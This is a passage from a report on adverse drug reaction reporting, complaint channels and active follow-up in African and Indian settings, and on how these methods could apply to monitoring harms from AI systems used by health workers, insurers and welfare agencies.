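Willingness alone does not produce reports. *Awareness, knowledge, attitude and practice of adverse drug reaction reporting* (Adisa and Omitogun, 2019) describes a survey of 80 health workers and 360 patients at primary care centres in Ibadan, Nigeria. All but one of the workers said they would report every reaction they saw, but only 17 said their centre had the reporting form. Of the patients, 8.6 per cent had heard of pharmacovigilance and 18.6 per cent had reported a reaction.

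Poor access to reporting forms is more of a problem in poorer countries, while most other obstacles are common everywhere. Ishaqui, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists*, reviewed 18 studies from high-income countries and 26 from low- and middle-income ones. Poor access to forms, reporting tools or computers came up in 61.5 per cent of the studies from poorer countries and 27.8 per cent of those from richer ones. Studies from richer countries were slightly more likely to mention fear of blame or legal trouble (72.2 against 65.4 per cent), lack of time and lack of feedback. Every study mentioned gaps in knowledge or training. These percentages measure how often researchers found a barrier, not how many health workers it stopped from reporting.

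### What can be learned from incomplete reports

Drug safety analysts often don't know how many people took a medicine, so they compare reports with other reports. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) takes the share of a drug's reports that mention a given reaction and divides it by the same share for all other drugs:

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]

Here a is the number of reports that link the drug to the reaction, and b is the number that link it to other reactions. For all other drugs, c is the number of reports of the same reaction, and d is the number of reports of other reactions.

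Suppose a database has 100 reports on a new drug, of which 8 mention liver injury, and 2,000 reports on other drugs, of which 40 mention it. Then a = 8, b = 92, c = 40 and d = 1,960. The shares are 8 per cent and 2 per cent, so the ratio is 4. Panajotovikj and Mestres count a drug and a reaction as a statistical signal if there are at least five reports and the lower end of the ratio's 95 per cent confidence interval is above 1. The new drug and liver injury meet both criteria, with eight reports and an interval from about 1.9 to 8.3.

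The table shows what happens to the same example when reporting changes. All the figures are illustrative.

| Change in reporting | a | b | c | d | Ratio | Signal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| None | 8 | 92 | 40 | 1,960 | 4.0 | Yes |
| Half of all reports on the new drug are missing | 4 | 46 | 40 | 1,960 | 4.0 | No, too few |
| Nine-tenths of all reports are missing | 0.8 | 9.2 | 4 | 196 | 4.0 | No, too few |
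| Three-quarters of reports linking the new drug to liver injury are missing | 2 | 92 | 40 | 1,960 | 1.1 | No |
| Publicity doubles the reports linking the new drug to liver injury | 16 | 92 | 40 | 1,960 | 7.4 | Yes |

Under-reporting does not change the ratio if it affects all of a drug's reports equally, because the same factor appears in the numerator and denominator and cancels out. This is true even if health workers report one drug much less than others. The ratio also barely changes if they under-report liver injury equally for every drug, as long as liver injury is a small share of the reports.

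The ratio is misleading when the probability of reporting depends on the combination of drug and reaction. A newspaper story linking the new drug to liver injury would raise the ratio. Health workers who report only when they are sure would lower it, because they are likely to be least sure about a reaction that nobody has yet linked to the drug. The method would then lack the reports it needs to find new harms.

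Even when the ratio is intact, there may be too few reports to use it. With a tenth as many reports, the expected number linking the drug to liver injury is 0.8, so the actual number will usually be zero or one. If reports arrive independently, the chance of getting five or more is about 1 in 700. If the original eight reports took a year to arrive, collecting five at a tenth of the rate would take more than six years on average, so under-reporting on this scale would delay the warning by years, even if it were uniform.

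Pooling reports from many countries gives larger numbers, but it can hide a harm concentrated in one region. *Serious adverse reactions associated with ivermectin* used VigiBase to compare sub-Saharan Africa with the rest of the world, and its results fit a known risk of encephalopathy, a brain disorder, in the African patients. Splitting the data this way only works if the region has supplied enough reports. According to the study, such comparisons also can't measure the real risk, because under-reporting differs between countries and nobody knows how many doses people received.

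### Attempts to raise reporting

The best evidence on raising reporting in a low-income country comes from Uganda. Kiguba, Ndagije and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse drug reaction reporting with the Med Safety app in Uganda*, randomly assigned health facilities that treated HIV patients with the drug dolutegravir to two groups. Pharmacists trained staff at all the facilities to recognise reactions and report them on paper or online. In one group, the pharmacists also helped staff install the Med Safety reporting app on their own phones. The analysis covered 367 facilities, with a median follow-up of just over three years.

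Facilities with the app sent 10.6 reports per 100,000 patient-months, against 5.9 in the other group. After statistical adjustment, the rate was 1.73 times as high (95 per cent confidence interval 1.26 to 2.37). This is a real improvement, but both rates are low, at roughly 1.3 and 0.7 reports a year for every 1,000 patients. If 6 per cent of reactions had been reported before, a similar improvement would raise that to about 10 per cent, leaving about 90 per cent unreported. The trial did not examine whether drugs had caused the additional reactions, because the national records on causality were too inconsistent.

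Kiguba and colleagues describe a trial in Laos with a much larger effect. Over four months, the reporting rate at a hospital that had an app was 10.5 times the rate at one that didn't. But with only one hospital in each group, any other difference between them, such as a keener head pharmacist, could have produced the result.

The evidence for text messages is weaker. Staff in the Ugandan trial received monthly reminders by text and WhatsApp for six months, but both groups got them, so the comparison cannot show whether the reminders helped. Ghana's short code lets patients report by text without going through a clinic, yet only one of the reports from Ho came from a patient, and all the health workers who reported there used paper. A channel that works on any phone is cheap to provide, but patients need to know it exists and believe that somebody will answer.

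### Monitoring algorithms like medicines

Balendran and colleagues build on the term "algorithmovigilance", which Embi proposed in 2021 for monitoring algorithms in healthcare. They argue that anybody in contact with a medical AI system, including patients, should be able to report a suspected harm. Hospitals should describe systems and events in the same terms, so that analysts can combine their reports. Investigators should then look for the cause, and patients and staff should receive a list of known harms that they can understand, like the leaflet in a medicine box. Balendran and colleagues think the same ideas apply outside healthcare.

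Some of this carries over well to AI, especially the principle that a suspicion is enough to justify a report. The reporting form is more of a problem. Balendran and colleagues suggest that a report could include the system's version, the hardware, how the data were processed, the other software involved and the sequence of events. A nurse or a benefits clerk will know little of this. Hardly any of the municipality's clinics sent in Ghana's form, even though it takes only five minutes. It would be more realistic to ask the reporter for the place, the date, a case number and what went wrong, and to make the deployer add the technical details from its own records. Balendran and colleagues also suggest using GitHub, a website where programmers track software faults, for reports without sensitive data. That would suit developers but not a community health worker who shares a phone with her family.

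A medicine has a name, a batch number and a dose. The patient can show the packet to a nurse, and the batch number helps trace a manufacturing fault, such as the contamination of the cough syrups that killed children in The Gambia in 2022. An AI system may change version without its users noticing. If the eight reports in the earlier example concerned a chatbot and were spread evenly over four versions, each version would have two, and none would reach the threshold of five. Combining the reports would bring the total back above the threshold but mix reports about faulty versions with reports about repaired ones.

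Patients also know that they have taken a pill, so they can connect it with a rash. Voluntary reporting can work for a health worker's diagnostic app or a farmer's chatbot because the user can see it, but it is a poor way to find errors in a hidden formula like the one that sets Kenya's insurance premiums.

The third difference is that AI often harms people by withholding something, such as a loan or a food ration. Drug safety systems also have trouble detecting this kind of harm. Scholefield and colleagues point out that treatment failure often goes unseen because it doesn't necessarily cause visible side effects. They counted African reports of the kinds of treatment failure that genetic differences can cause. These made up at most 7.5 per cent of the reported reactions for each of the 54 medicines, though nobody knows what the share would be with full reporting.

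The proportional reporting ratio also fails for wrongful refusals. If 90 per cent of the reports about every welfare system concern refusals, the ratio for each system will be about 1, even if one of them wrongly refuses ten times as many people as the others. It is better to compare wrongful refusals with the total number of decisions. A ministry or lender normally has a record of how many decisions it made, whereas a drug regulator often does not know how many people took a drug.

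### A substitute for stopping the drug

Balendran and colleagues propose two tests to help establish whether an AI system was at fault. In a reproducibility test, investigators recreate the conditions of the error to see whether it happens again. In an ablation study, they remove or replace one component at a time, such as a camera or software that prepares the data, to find which one caused the error.

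For an insurance formula, an investigator could enter a household's original answers into the version that set the premium and check that the same figure comes out. Changing one answer at a time, such as the type of toilet, would then show how much each answer added to the premium. A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, so the investigator would have to repeat the question many times and count the dangerous answers. Unlike a rechallenge, these tests put no patient at risk, because they run on a stored copy of the system. But they are only possible if the deployer has kept the inputs, the settings and the exact version.

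Reproducing a wrong output does not prove that it harmed anybody. If a chatbot recommends the wrong dose for a child, an investigator still has to find out whether the health worker followed the advice and whether the dose explains the child's illness. This is ordinary medical causality assessment, and it needs the patient's records as well as the software's.

The closest equivalent to a dechallenge is to stop using the system and see whether the harm stops. This will rarely settle a single case, because switching off the software does not undo the harm to a family that went without food last month. The test makes more sense for a group. A ministry could go back to an earlier version in randomly chosen districts, or have officials decide a sample of cases by hand. If wrongful refusals fell there and stayed the same elsewhere, the system would be the likely cause. Without the other districts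 for comparison, the ministry could not tell whether the fall came from a change in the eligibility rules that month.

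## Complaint channels for people who rarely complain

A complaint channel is any way for an affected person to report a problem and seek redress, such as a refund or the reversal of a wrong decision. People seem more willing to report a problem when they may get something in return, which is usually not the case with drug reactions. For *Financial Consumer Protection Survey (FCPS) Kenya 2025*, Blackmon, Hochhalter and colleagues (2025) interviewed 1,000 users of mobile money and similar services in Kenyan markets. Of those who had lost money to fraud, unexpected fees or poor service in the past year, 43 per cent had sought redress. By comparison, only about 6 per cent of drug reactions are reported, although that figure counts reactions rather than people.

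The 43 per cent includes people who went to an agent, a network operator or the police, so the share who told the provider can't be higher and is probably lower. These people could also see that money was missing. People wrongly refused a loan because of a credit score see no such loss, and would probably complain much less often.

A complaint channel helps people only if they learn that it exists, can reach it, describe the problem, convince someone that the problem is real, get an answer, and are not harmed for complaining.

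### Finding the channel and reaching it

*Building ICT-Based Information Flows to Improve Citizen-Government Engagement* (Chakraborty, 2018) describes an automated phone survey in four districts of Bihar, Jharkhand and Madhya Pradesh in India. More than half the respondents did not know that their state had a complaint helpline. The share among all residents may be higher, because people who answer phone surveys are probably better connected than their neighbours.

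South Africa's health department avoids much of this problem with MomConnect, a free messaging service for pregnant women and new mothers. Users can reply to any message with a question, compliment or complaint, so they don't have to look for a separate number (Health-e News, *Pregnant women and mothers happy with MomConnect*, 2019). An insurer could do the same by accepting replies to the text message that announces a premium. Even so, *The MomConnect helpdesk* (Xiong, Kamunyori and Sebidi, 2018) found that only about 8 per cent of registered users had contacted the helpdesk, most of them for information about motherhood.

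Complaining can also cost money. In the Kenyan survey, 36 per cent of those who sought redress spent money on it, for example on airtime or travel. They spent $3.09 on average, while the median loss to fraud was $19. Two Indian voice services make the call free for the caller, who rings and hangs up, and the service pays to call back. One is CGNet Swara, a citizen journalism service in central India, and the other is Mobile Vaani, a community media network run by the company Gram Vaani. According to GSMA (2024), the mobile industry's association, Mobile Vaani works on basic phones and needs only three number keys.

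A quarter of the Kenyan interviewees had struggled to reach customer care in the past year. Men, city dwellers, and wealthier, better-educated people reported this more often. Poor rural women probably reported it less because they call less, since companies are unlikely to be answering them faster. A deployer that measures access by asking its callers will therefore miss the people who have the least access.

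Women may also have less privacy on the phone. Women in the Kenyan survey were more likely than men to say that somebody else knew their PIN or password, usually a partner or another member of the household. In IPA's *Kenya Consumer Survey Report*, an earlier survey by the same organisation, 12 per cent of users shared their phone with a spouse. Both surveys covered only people who already used digital finance, so they provide little information about women with no phone, who need a channel they can use in person.

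### Stating the problem

The government of Madhya Pradesh opened a helpline with 300 operators in 2014. *ICT-Enabled Grievance Redressal in Central India* (Marathe, O'Neill and colleagues, 2016) compares it with CGNet Swara. In one call the paper describes, the caller first said there was no water. The operator asked about a hand pump, then about the water tankers, and learned that somebody's new balcony was blocking the road. The operator registered a complaint about illegal construction. A caller who tells an insurer "I can't pay this" also needs someone to ask questions that identify the underlying problem.

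CGNet Swara gives callers up to three minutes to record a message in any language. The state helpline's operators work in Hindi, and they ask callers who don't speak it to find someone who does and ring again. But if a CGNet Swara recording is missing a detail, a moderator has to track the caller down, and many messages from places with poor signal stay unpublished because nobody can reach the caller.

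In *A qualitative, participatory study to identify barriers and facilitators to women's uptake*, which covers health hotlines in Malawi and Mozambique, most women preferred a person to a recording but became less satisfied when calls went unanswered or waits were long. A reasonable compromise is to let people leave a message in their own language at any hour and have a speaker of that language call back.

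Official translations don't work for everyone. MomConnect works in 11 languages, but foreign nationals who spoke none of them had trouble understanding it. Some South African women preferred English because the messages in their own languages sounded "bombastic", according to *A Stakeholder-Centered mHealth Implementation Inquiry Within the Digital Health Innovation Ecosystem*.

A complaint can be hard to recognise when it is worded politely. Engelhard, Copley and colleagues (2018), in *Optimising mHealth helpdesk responsiveness in South Africa*, analysed 65,768 messages that MomConnect's helpdesk received over nearly nine months. The messages included 3,121 compliments and only 361 complaints. One woman thanked clinic staff for their hard work before adding that some of them used painful words and told people about her "status", presumably meaning HIV. If a menu had made her choose between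 a compliment and a complaint, she might well have chosen the compliment. Gratitude and deference also discourage complaints about lending apps, and people probably feel more of both towards a free clinic or a cash grant.

### Convincing somebody

Operators at the Madhya Pradesh helpline thought about 95 per cent of complaints were genuine, while officials thought the figure was close to 25 per cent. One official was annoyed that someone had complained because they didn't know whether their bank account was under the right scheme. With an AI system, that uncertainty is a good reason to get in touch, since asking may be the only way for someone to find out how the system has classified them.

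CGNet Swara checks complaints with local contacts before publishing them, and it rejects personal problems that don't affect other people. That rule suits a campaigning service with few staff, but it could exclude AI harms such as a wrong premium, which looks like a personal problem until somebody compares it with other premiums. Chakraborty classified about 210 grievances that Mobile Vaani's volunteers had helped to resolve, and only 4 per cent concerned relief for an individual or family. The rest were mostly shared problems such as broken hand pumps and missing roads. A channel for AI harms has to accept individual cases and make the deployer look for patterns across them.

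The person who reviews a complaint also needs to do more than repeat the original decision. A farmer in Madhya Pradesh had lost a soybean crop, received no compensation, and wanted the reference number of the official damage survey. An official replied that the loss was under 25 per cent, too small to qualify. The farmer objected, and the complaint went up two levels, where another official repeated the reply word for word and closed the case. Nobody supplied the survey number. Marathe and colleagues saw repeated replies in over 40 per cent of the 44 complaints they observed, and one person received the same reply eleven times.

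An AI system makes it easier for a review to repeat the original error, because an official can run the same data through the same formula. A proper review would start by reading the recorded answers back to the household and correcting any mistakes. If the answers are right but the result is implausible, someone needs the authority to overrule the formula.

### Getting an answer

The four services count their results so differently that their success rates can't be compared.

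| Service | Period | Complaints | Recorded outcome |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Madhya Pradesh helpline | July 2014 to March 2016 | 1,761,992 | 62% closed with the caller "satisfied", 20% closed by senior officials without asking the caller |
| CGNet Swara | 2010 to March 2016 | 8,832 published reports, mostly complaints | 400 reports of a solved problem |
| Mobile Vaani pilot | Six months, four districts | About 450 | 30 resolved |
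| MomConnect | October 2016 to July 2017 | 361 | Usually passed to the clinic concerned |

The state helpline's 62 per cent resolution rate is too high. Not knowing what else to do, one man told the operator he was satisfied after getting the same response from officials at all four levels. The helpline also counts a complaint as resolved if the operator can't reach the complainant after several attempts. CGNet Swara probably undercounts its successes, because it counts one only when somebody calls back to report it. Its successes are also larger, benefiting an average of 61 people in the 95 reports that gave a number.

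The Mobile Vaani pilot resolved 30 of about 450 complaints, or 7 per cent. Its volunteers took up only 40 to 45 of the complaints and resolved roughly 70 per cent of those. The volunteers chose which cases to take, so the higher figure doesn't show how often they would succeed with the rest if they had time for them.

A deployer could get a more accurate figure by paying an outside organisation to call a random sample of people whose complaints it has closed. The caller should ask what each person received, such as a refund or a ration, and whether they are satisfied.

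### Staying safe afterwards

Marathe and colleagues compared two Indian complaint services, both of which reveal who complained. The state helpline sends the complainant's name and phone number to the official responsible. CGNet Swara publishes recordings that are supposed to include the contributor's name and address, although some contributors find it easier to discuss sensitive subjects with a machine than with a person. Publicity can protect complainants by putting officials under scrutiny, but it can also expose complainants to pressure. One man who used the state helpline, himself a government clerk, gave up after another official and a politician pressured him.

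MomConnect passes complaints to the clinic concerned. Engelhard and colleagues found 32 reports of mistreatment at health facilities. In 23 cases, the helpdesk sent the woman a standard reply saying it would log her complaint with the department and her facility. In three cases, it sent her back to the clinic that had mistreated her. None of the 32 mentioned a bribe or a physical assault, which may mean that both were rare or that women were afraid to report them.

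The helpdesk also received 39 reports of violence by partners or relatives. In its standard reply, it tells the woman she has a right to seek help and gives her a helpline number. This is good advice, but on a shared phone the violent partner may read it first.

Anonymous complaints can help spot patterns, but nobody can correct a premium without knowing whose it is. A deployer can reduce the danger to people who give their names by having staff in another office handle the case and telling the original official only what is needed to correct it. Text messages can give a reference number and a time to call without mentioning the complaint.

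### What Principle 31 requires

The usual standard for complaint systems outside the courts is Principle 31 of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. The UN's human rights office (OHCHR, 2021) describes its criteria as a benchmark for designing, assessing and revising such systems. The criteria apply to both public and private systems, except for the last one in the table, which applies only to channels that an organisation runs itself. The right-hand column applies the criteria to AI.

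| Criterion | What it asks for | What a deployer of AI would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Users trust the channel, and somebody answers for its fairness | Keep reviewers independent of the team that runs the system |
| Accessible | Users know about it and get help with any barriers | Put a free number on every decision, and hire staff who speak the local languages |
| Predictable | The steps, time limits and possible outcomes are clear | Give a date for the answer, and say whether staff can overrule the system |
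| Equitable | Complainants can get the information and advice they need | Give people the data the system used about them, with free help to understand it |
| Transparent | Complainants hear about progress, and the public can judge results | Send updates, and publish the number of complaints and corrected decisions |
| Rights-compatible | Outcomes respect human rights | Repay money or restore benefits, and leave people free to go to court |
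| A source of continuous learning | The operator uses complaints to prevent more harm | Look for everyone affected by the same error |
| Based on engagement and dialogue | The operator consults users and settles complaints by talking to them | Test the channel with people who share phones or can't read |

According to Shift's *Piloting principles for effective company stakeholders grievance mechanisms*, the criteria came out of five pilot projects. They are sensible but set no numerical targets, so a deployer can claim to follow them even if hardly anyone calls. Doing well on one criterion doesn't guarantee doing well on the others. The Madhya Pradesh helpline, for example, is very predictable, with a complaint number, a seven-day limit at each level and automatic escalation, but the soybean farmer still didn't get the survey number.

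### Intermediaries who complain for others

According to The India Forum (2021), centralised digital complaint systems have left out many people who can't use the technology or supply the required documents. Some of these people will talk to someone they know. Gram Vaani trains community volunteers to explain benefit rules, file complaints and take them to more senior officials if nothing happens. In Chakraborty's pilot, volunteers could use an app to record complaints for other people.

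The volunteers' help depends largely on status and personal contacts. Most of the ten active volunteers had degrees, and many knew local officials. One family had trouble feeding itself because it was missing from the list of households below the poverty line. A volunteer knew the village head, who arranged temporary benefits. This met the family's need, but such a favour may leave no record of the error, and it would not help other families missing from the list. If the list came from an algorithm, the volunteer should also file a report so that someone can check for similar cases.

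India also has walk-in help centres for its rural employment scheme. Their staff help people file complaints, keep them informed and sometimes organise public hearings. Officials in some districts hold their own hearings every week or month. These meetings give people without phones a chance to speak, and neighbours can discover that they have the same problem. But a public meeting is a bad place to accuse a village head or disclose a debt, so a visiting desk could offer private conversations the same day, ideally with a woman on the staff.

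Intermediaries can have interests of their own. Gram Vaani pays its volunteers in proportion to the number of calls from their areas, mainly to cover expenses. This rewards them for publicising the service, but not for pursuing a difficult case. The pilot added no payment of its own. Volunteers also depend on the goodwill of officials, and one of CGNet Swara's local organisers described having to avoid being too intrusive.

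The conflict is worse if the deployer pays the intermediary. An agent who earns a commission on each loan would lose money by telling borrowers that the lender's scoring is unfair, and a health worker whose contract depends on an app's success may prefer not to mention its errors. An outside funder could pay for complaint work at a flat rate, whatever the number or outcome of complaints. Users also need a way around the intermediary, such as a phone number for an independent office. If one agent's customers never complain but similar customers elsewhere do, the office should call some of that agent's customers.

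### When complaints outnumber answers

Opening a channel can do harm if nobody answers. Local experts told Chakraborty that people with unresolved complaints damaged the state helplines' reputation. In the Kenyan survey, 31 per cent of those dissatisfied with the outcome of a complaint later switched provider, or cut back on or stopped using digital finance, compared with 10 per cent of those who were satisfied. Some of this difference may arise because the dissatisfied people had more serious problems, but it is still a good reason to take the risk seriously. People who have given up on a service also stop complaining about it, which can make the service look better.

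A campaign that succeeds in drawing more complaints can leave most callers with a worse experience than before if staff can't handle the increase. Suppose an insurer receives 60 complaints a week and its staff can settle 80. If a radio campaign doubles the number of complaints to 120, the backlog grows by 40 a week. After 13 weeks it reaches 520, and a new caller has to wait six and a half weeks.

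MomConnect's helpdesk received about 250 queries a day in 2018, according to Barron, Peter and colleagues (2018), in *Mobile health messaging service and helpdesk for South African mothers (MomConnect)*. The move to WhatsApp raised this to over 1,000, more than the operators could handle. Reach Digital Health's *The Power of Dialogue* describes the AI service that was then added to answer questions. For complaints, more staff would not have been enough. None of the six provincial and district coordinators interviewed for MEASURE Evaluation's *Assessment of the Effectiveness of the MomConnect Helpdesk* (2018) had been trained to handle complaints, and all said that they and clinic staff lacked the skills or resources to deal with many of them.

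Software can help staff find urgent messages. Engelhard and colleagues trained a simple classifier to copy the labels that helpdesk staff gave to messages. For uncommon labels, it correctly left out at least 98 per cent of the messages that didn't belong. If it caught all 361 complaints and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the other 65,407 messages, staff would have about 1,670 messages to check. Only about one in five would be a complaint, because complaints are so rare, but one person could read the six or seven messages flagged each day. The more serious risk is that the classifier misses a complaint, so staff should also read a random sample of the messages it doesn't flag.

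The insurer in the example could advertise its channel in one district at a time, waiting until the backlog is manageable before moving to the next. It could also sort complaints by cause. If 300 of the 520 waiting households have the same error in their premiums, correcting the formula and recalculating everyone's premium would settle those cases together and help households that never called. A deployer that can do neither should at least tell callers how long they will wait.

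### A short intake script

The script below is for an operator, a visiting desk or an intermediary. Callers don't need to know or mention that AI was involved.

1. Is this a safe time to talk?
2. What happened? Please tell me in your own words.
3. Is anybody ill, in danger or without food because of it?
4. When and where did it happen, and to whom?
5. What did you expect to happen instead?
6. How did you find out: from a person, a message, a paper or a screen?
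7. Do you have a message, paper or number about it? It's fine if you don't.
8. Do you know anybody else with the same problem?
9. What would you like us to do?
10. How can we reach you safely, and is there anybody we shouldn't tell?

The operator then reads the complaint back, gives the caller a reference number and says when to expect a reply. If the caller answers yes to the third question, the operator should get help first and finish the form later.

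The operator should write down or record the caller's own words before choosing a category. Of the complaints that Marathe and colleagues downloaded from the Madhya Pradesh helpline, 29.4 per cent were in the category "other", from which an investigator can learn nothing. Calls to that helpline lasted just under four minutes on average, and most were simple requests for information, so ten questions may be too many at busy times. A recorded version could include only the second, fourth and tenth questions and leave the rest for the return call.

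Afterwards, the deployer's staff add the name and version of any automated system involved and the data it used. They should check for such a system in every complaint about a decision, even if the caller mentions only a person. For example, a caller may say that the shopkeeper refused to hand over the rations, when the shopkeeper was following a screen that showed the fingerprint didn't match.

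## Following up users instead of waiting for reports

A complaint channel records only the people who complain. Active surveillance means contacting people who have used a product and asking what has happened to them since, whether or not they have complained. Health researchers in Africa have done this for malaria and HIV medicines, partly because voluntary reports were so few. An Indian state government tried something similar by calling farmers about their cash payments, and the prospect of the calls improved the service before anyone had seen the results.

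### Cohort event monitoring

Cohort event monitoring follows a group of patients from the start of treatment and records everything that happens to their health. WHO's *A practical handbook on the pharmacovigilance of antimalarial medicines* (2007) describes these steps:

1. Choose the clinics and enrol every patient who receives the medicine, including children and people with other diseases, until the group reaches about 10,000. Leave out anyone whom staff did not see at the start of treatment.
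2. Before the first dose, record who the patient is, their other illnesses and medicines, and any health problem in the past seven days.
3. Record the brand, the dose, the dates and any missed tablets.
4. About a week later, ask about every new or worse problem since treatment began, including accidents, hospital stays and deaths. Clinicians do not judge what caused it.
5. Divide the number of events by the number of patients, and compare the result with the week before treatment or with another medicine.

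Staff record all events, not only suspected reactions, because people won't suspect a reaction that isn't yet known. A patient who falls off a bicycle will not blame the malaria tablets, but 30 such falls in one cohort might reveal that the tablets cause dizziness. Recording all events is also the method's main advantage for AI, because a mother who doesn't know that the health worker consulted an app can still report that her child had a fit. Researchers also know how many people they followed, so they can calculate a rate, which they can't do from voluntary reports.

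The comparison in the last step is difficult. WHO considers the week before treatment the most satisfactory control, but people with malaria are already ill that week, so vomiting caused by the disease can hide vomiting caused by the drug. WHO also suggests assigning patients at random to one of two medicines and comparing the groups. *Safety of Artemisinin-Based Combination Therapies in Nigeria* (Bassi, Osakwe and colleagues, 2013) describes a pilot in which staff were meant to alternate two drug combinations among 3,010 patients. They cannot have alternated strictly, since 1,919 patients received one combination and 1,068 the other. The first group had 68.7 events per 100 patients and the second had 16.6. Part of a gap this large is probably real, but the second group also contained more small children, and the youngest cannot report symptoms such as dizziness.

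### A malaria cohort in Ghana

*Feasibility and cost of using mobile phones for capturing drug safety information* (Kukula, Dodoo and colleagues, 2015) gives the fullest account of how such a programme runs. In 2011 the researchers enrolled 4,270 malaria patients at 21 health facilities in a largely rural district near Accra. About 87 per cent of the patients they followed up had given a phone number, and staff checked that each number worked by ringing it before the patient left. Field officers telephoned patients a few days after treatment began. If three attempts failed, or the patient had no phone or preferred not to use one, an officer went to the house by motorbike.

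The researchers lost touch with only 79 patients, and 67 withdrew. Among the 4,124 who remained, 27 per cent reported at least one problem, most often drowsiness, dizziness, vomiting or weakness. Officers interviewed 65 per cent by phone and the rest at home.

The average call used 2.70 cedis of airtime. The average visit covered 10.7 kilometres, which comes to about 4.80 cedis at the research centre's motorbike rate. The published dollar figures conflict, but $2.00 a call and $3.20 a visit fit these amounts best. At those prices, reaching all 4,124 patients cost about $10,000. That excludes wages and data entry, so the full cost was probably much higher. Other African programmes of this kind have run late and over budget.

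Patients reported about 56 events per 100 people visited at home and 38 per 100 interviewed by phone, based on the published counts. Kukula and colleagues conclude that reporting was slightly higher by phone, but the phone total was higher only because officers phoned more patients. Nobody assigned patients to calls or visits at random, so those visited at home may have been sicker. But people may also tell a visitor more than they would mention in a four-minute call.

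Rates from different cohorts are therefore hard to compare. *Prospective observational study to evaluate the clinical safety of … Eurartesim* (Baiden, Oduro and colleagues, 2015) followed 10,925 patients in four African countries and lost touch with 96. Only 5 per cent reported any event, and 32 events were serious. The medicine was different, but the researchers also selected and questioned their patients differently. *Evaluating harm associated with anti-malarial drugs* (Allen, Chandler and colleagues, 2013) warns that such differences in method complicate any comparison. The figures of 5 and 27 per cent therefore don't establish that one drug is five times safer than the other.

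Baiden and colleagues also took repeated heart tracings in a subgroup of 1,002 patients. In three of them, a measure of heart rhythm passed a danger threshold after the last dose but soon fell again. None of the three had symptoms, so no interview could have revealed this. A household likewise cannot tell a caller that its insurance premium is wrong. Follow-up interviews therefore work best for harms that people can feel or see.

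### Sentinel sites and targeted reporting

*Pharmacovigilance of antimalarial treatment in Africa* describes active follow-up as probably the ideal method but the least practical, because it is expensive and it is hard to find out who took a medicine. Identifying users should be easier for AI, since a deployer's records usually list the people who used the system, though not those for whom an intermediary used it.

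One way to save money is to use sentinel sites, a few clinics where trained staff record events thoroughly. *Sentinel Site Active Surveillance of Safety of First-Line Antiretroviral Medicines in Namibia* describes two HIV clinics where doctors used a form in each new patient's file to note at every visit whether anything had gone wrong. The clinics enrolled 413 patients in about nine months. This could work well for a diagnostic app. But clinics with trained staff are also most likely to notice a bad recommendation before it reaches the patient, so their harm rate may be lower than elsewhere. At least some sites should therefore be remote and short of staff.

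Targeted reporting is even cheaper. Health workers report suspected reactions as usual, but only for one group of patients, such as those starting an HIV medicine. This method still depends on somebody noticing the reaction. According to *Antiretroviral adverse drug reactions pharmacovigilance in Harare City, Zimbabwe, 2017*, 38 of 52 staff said they detected reactions when patients complained, and only 9 asked patients how they were responding to treatment. For AI, targeted reporting makes most sense when the danger is already known, such as a chatbot that confuses adult and child doses.

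Every version of follow-up is harder when harms take months to appear, because more people are lost along the way. The malaria cohorts lost 1 or 2 per cent of their patients over a few days or weeks. *Routine data underestimates the incidence of first-line antiretroviral drug discontinuations* covers 15,396 South African patients on HIV treatment, and their clinics had lost touch with 17 per cent after a median of about a year. A study of farming advice has to last until the harvest, and a study of loans has to last until the debt falls due, so losses in both are likely to be closer to the South African figure.

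### The calls to Telangana's farmers

In May 2018 the government of Telangana, a state in southern India, began giving 5.7 million landholding farmers 4,000 rupees (about $55) an acre to buy seed and fertiliser before the monsoon. It had no bank details for them, so it handed out paper cheques worth about $900 million in all. An agricultural officer in each sub-district held one meeting per village. A farmer who missed it had to collect the cheque from an office, which required signatures from two officials.

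In *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery using Phone-Based Monitoring*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues (2020) worked with the government to test whether monitoring would get more of the cheques to farmers. They randomly chose 122 of the 498 officers. On 2 May, six days before the first meetings, the state's commissioner of agriculture told these officers by video that a call centre would phone at least 100 of their farmers to ask whether and when each had received the money and whether anyone had demanded a bribe. The officers and their supervisors would get a report with ratings. The department did not tell the other officers. About half of those the researchers surveyed in June had heard of the scheme anyway, but only 4 per cent believed it covered them.

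The call centre worked from 29 May to 15 June. It tried each number up to six times and completed 22,127 interviews of about four minutes each, some of them in the comparison areas for research purposes. The researchers judged the effect on payments using bank records rather than these interviews. The records showed whether and when each of the 5.7 million cheques had been cashed.

In the comparison areas, 69 per cent of farmers cashed their cheques before the monsoon and 83 per cent did so eventually. Where officers expected the calls, these figures were 2.4 and 1.3 percentage points higher. The 1.3-point increase is 7.8 per cent of the farmers who would otherwise have gone unpaid, or about 17,800 people, who received roughly $1 million in total. The calls in the monitored areas cost $36,000, or 3.6 cents for each extra dollar delivered. These estimates are imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence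 interval for the 1.3-point increase runs from about 0.1 to 2.6 points, so the true cost per extra dollar could be half as much or many times more.

The farmers with the least land gained the most, at 2.2 points. J-PAL's *Using Cell Phones to Monitor the Delivery of Government Payments to Farmers* explains that the researchers had worried about harming the poor, because officers could see which farmers had listed phone numbers and might neglect the rest. They found no sign of this. Farmers without phones gained about as much as the others.

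### A better service and a patchy measurement

The improvement came from the officers' expectation of being monitored. By the time the reports reached the officers in July, farmers had already cashed 95 per cent of the cheques they would ever cash. The calls did not work as reminders, since the farmers the call centre had picked were no more likely to cash a cheque than their neighbours.

This effect carries over to AI only where people can change the outcome. A clerk who expects the applicant to be called may check a suspicious refusal before confirming it, and help desk staff may answer the phone. But follow-up calls do not change the output of an algorithm, such as the one Telangana has used to screen welfare claims. The experiment also covered only one season. Over a longer period, officers may stop caring about bad ratings if they learn that the ratings have no consequences.

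The calls worked less well as a measurement. Farmers' answers about cashing their cheques matched the bank records in 88.6 per cent of cases, which is good for a four-minute interview. But when Muralidharan and colleagues used the interviews to rank pairs of officers in the same district, the order differed from the bank's for 31 per cent of pairs. About 22 percentage points of that came from the small number of farmers interviewed per officer, and calling around 300 farmers in each sub-district would have cut those 22 points to about 10. They recommend using such data to decide which officers to encourage or push, but not which to suspend or promote. The interview sample of 22,000 was also too small to detect the improvement on its own, since the difference was only one or two points.

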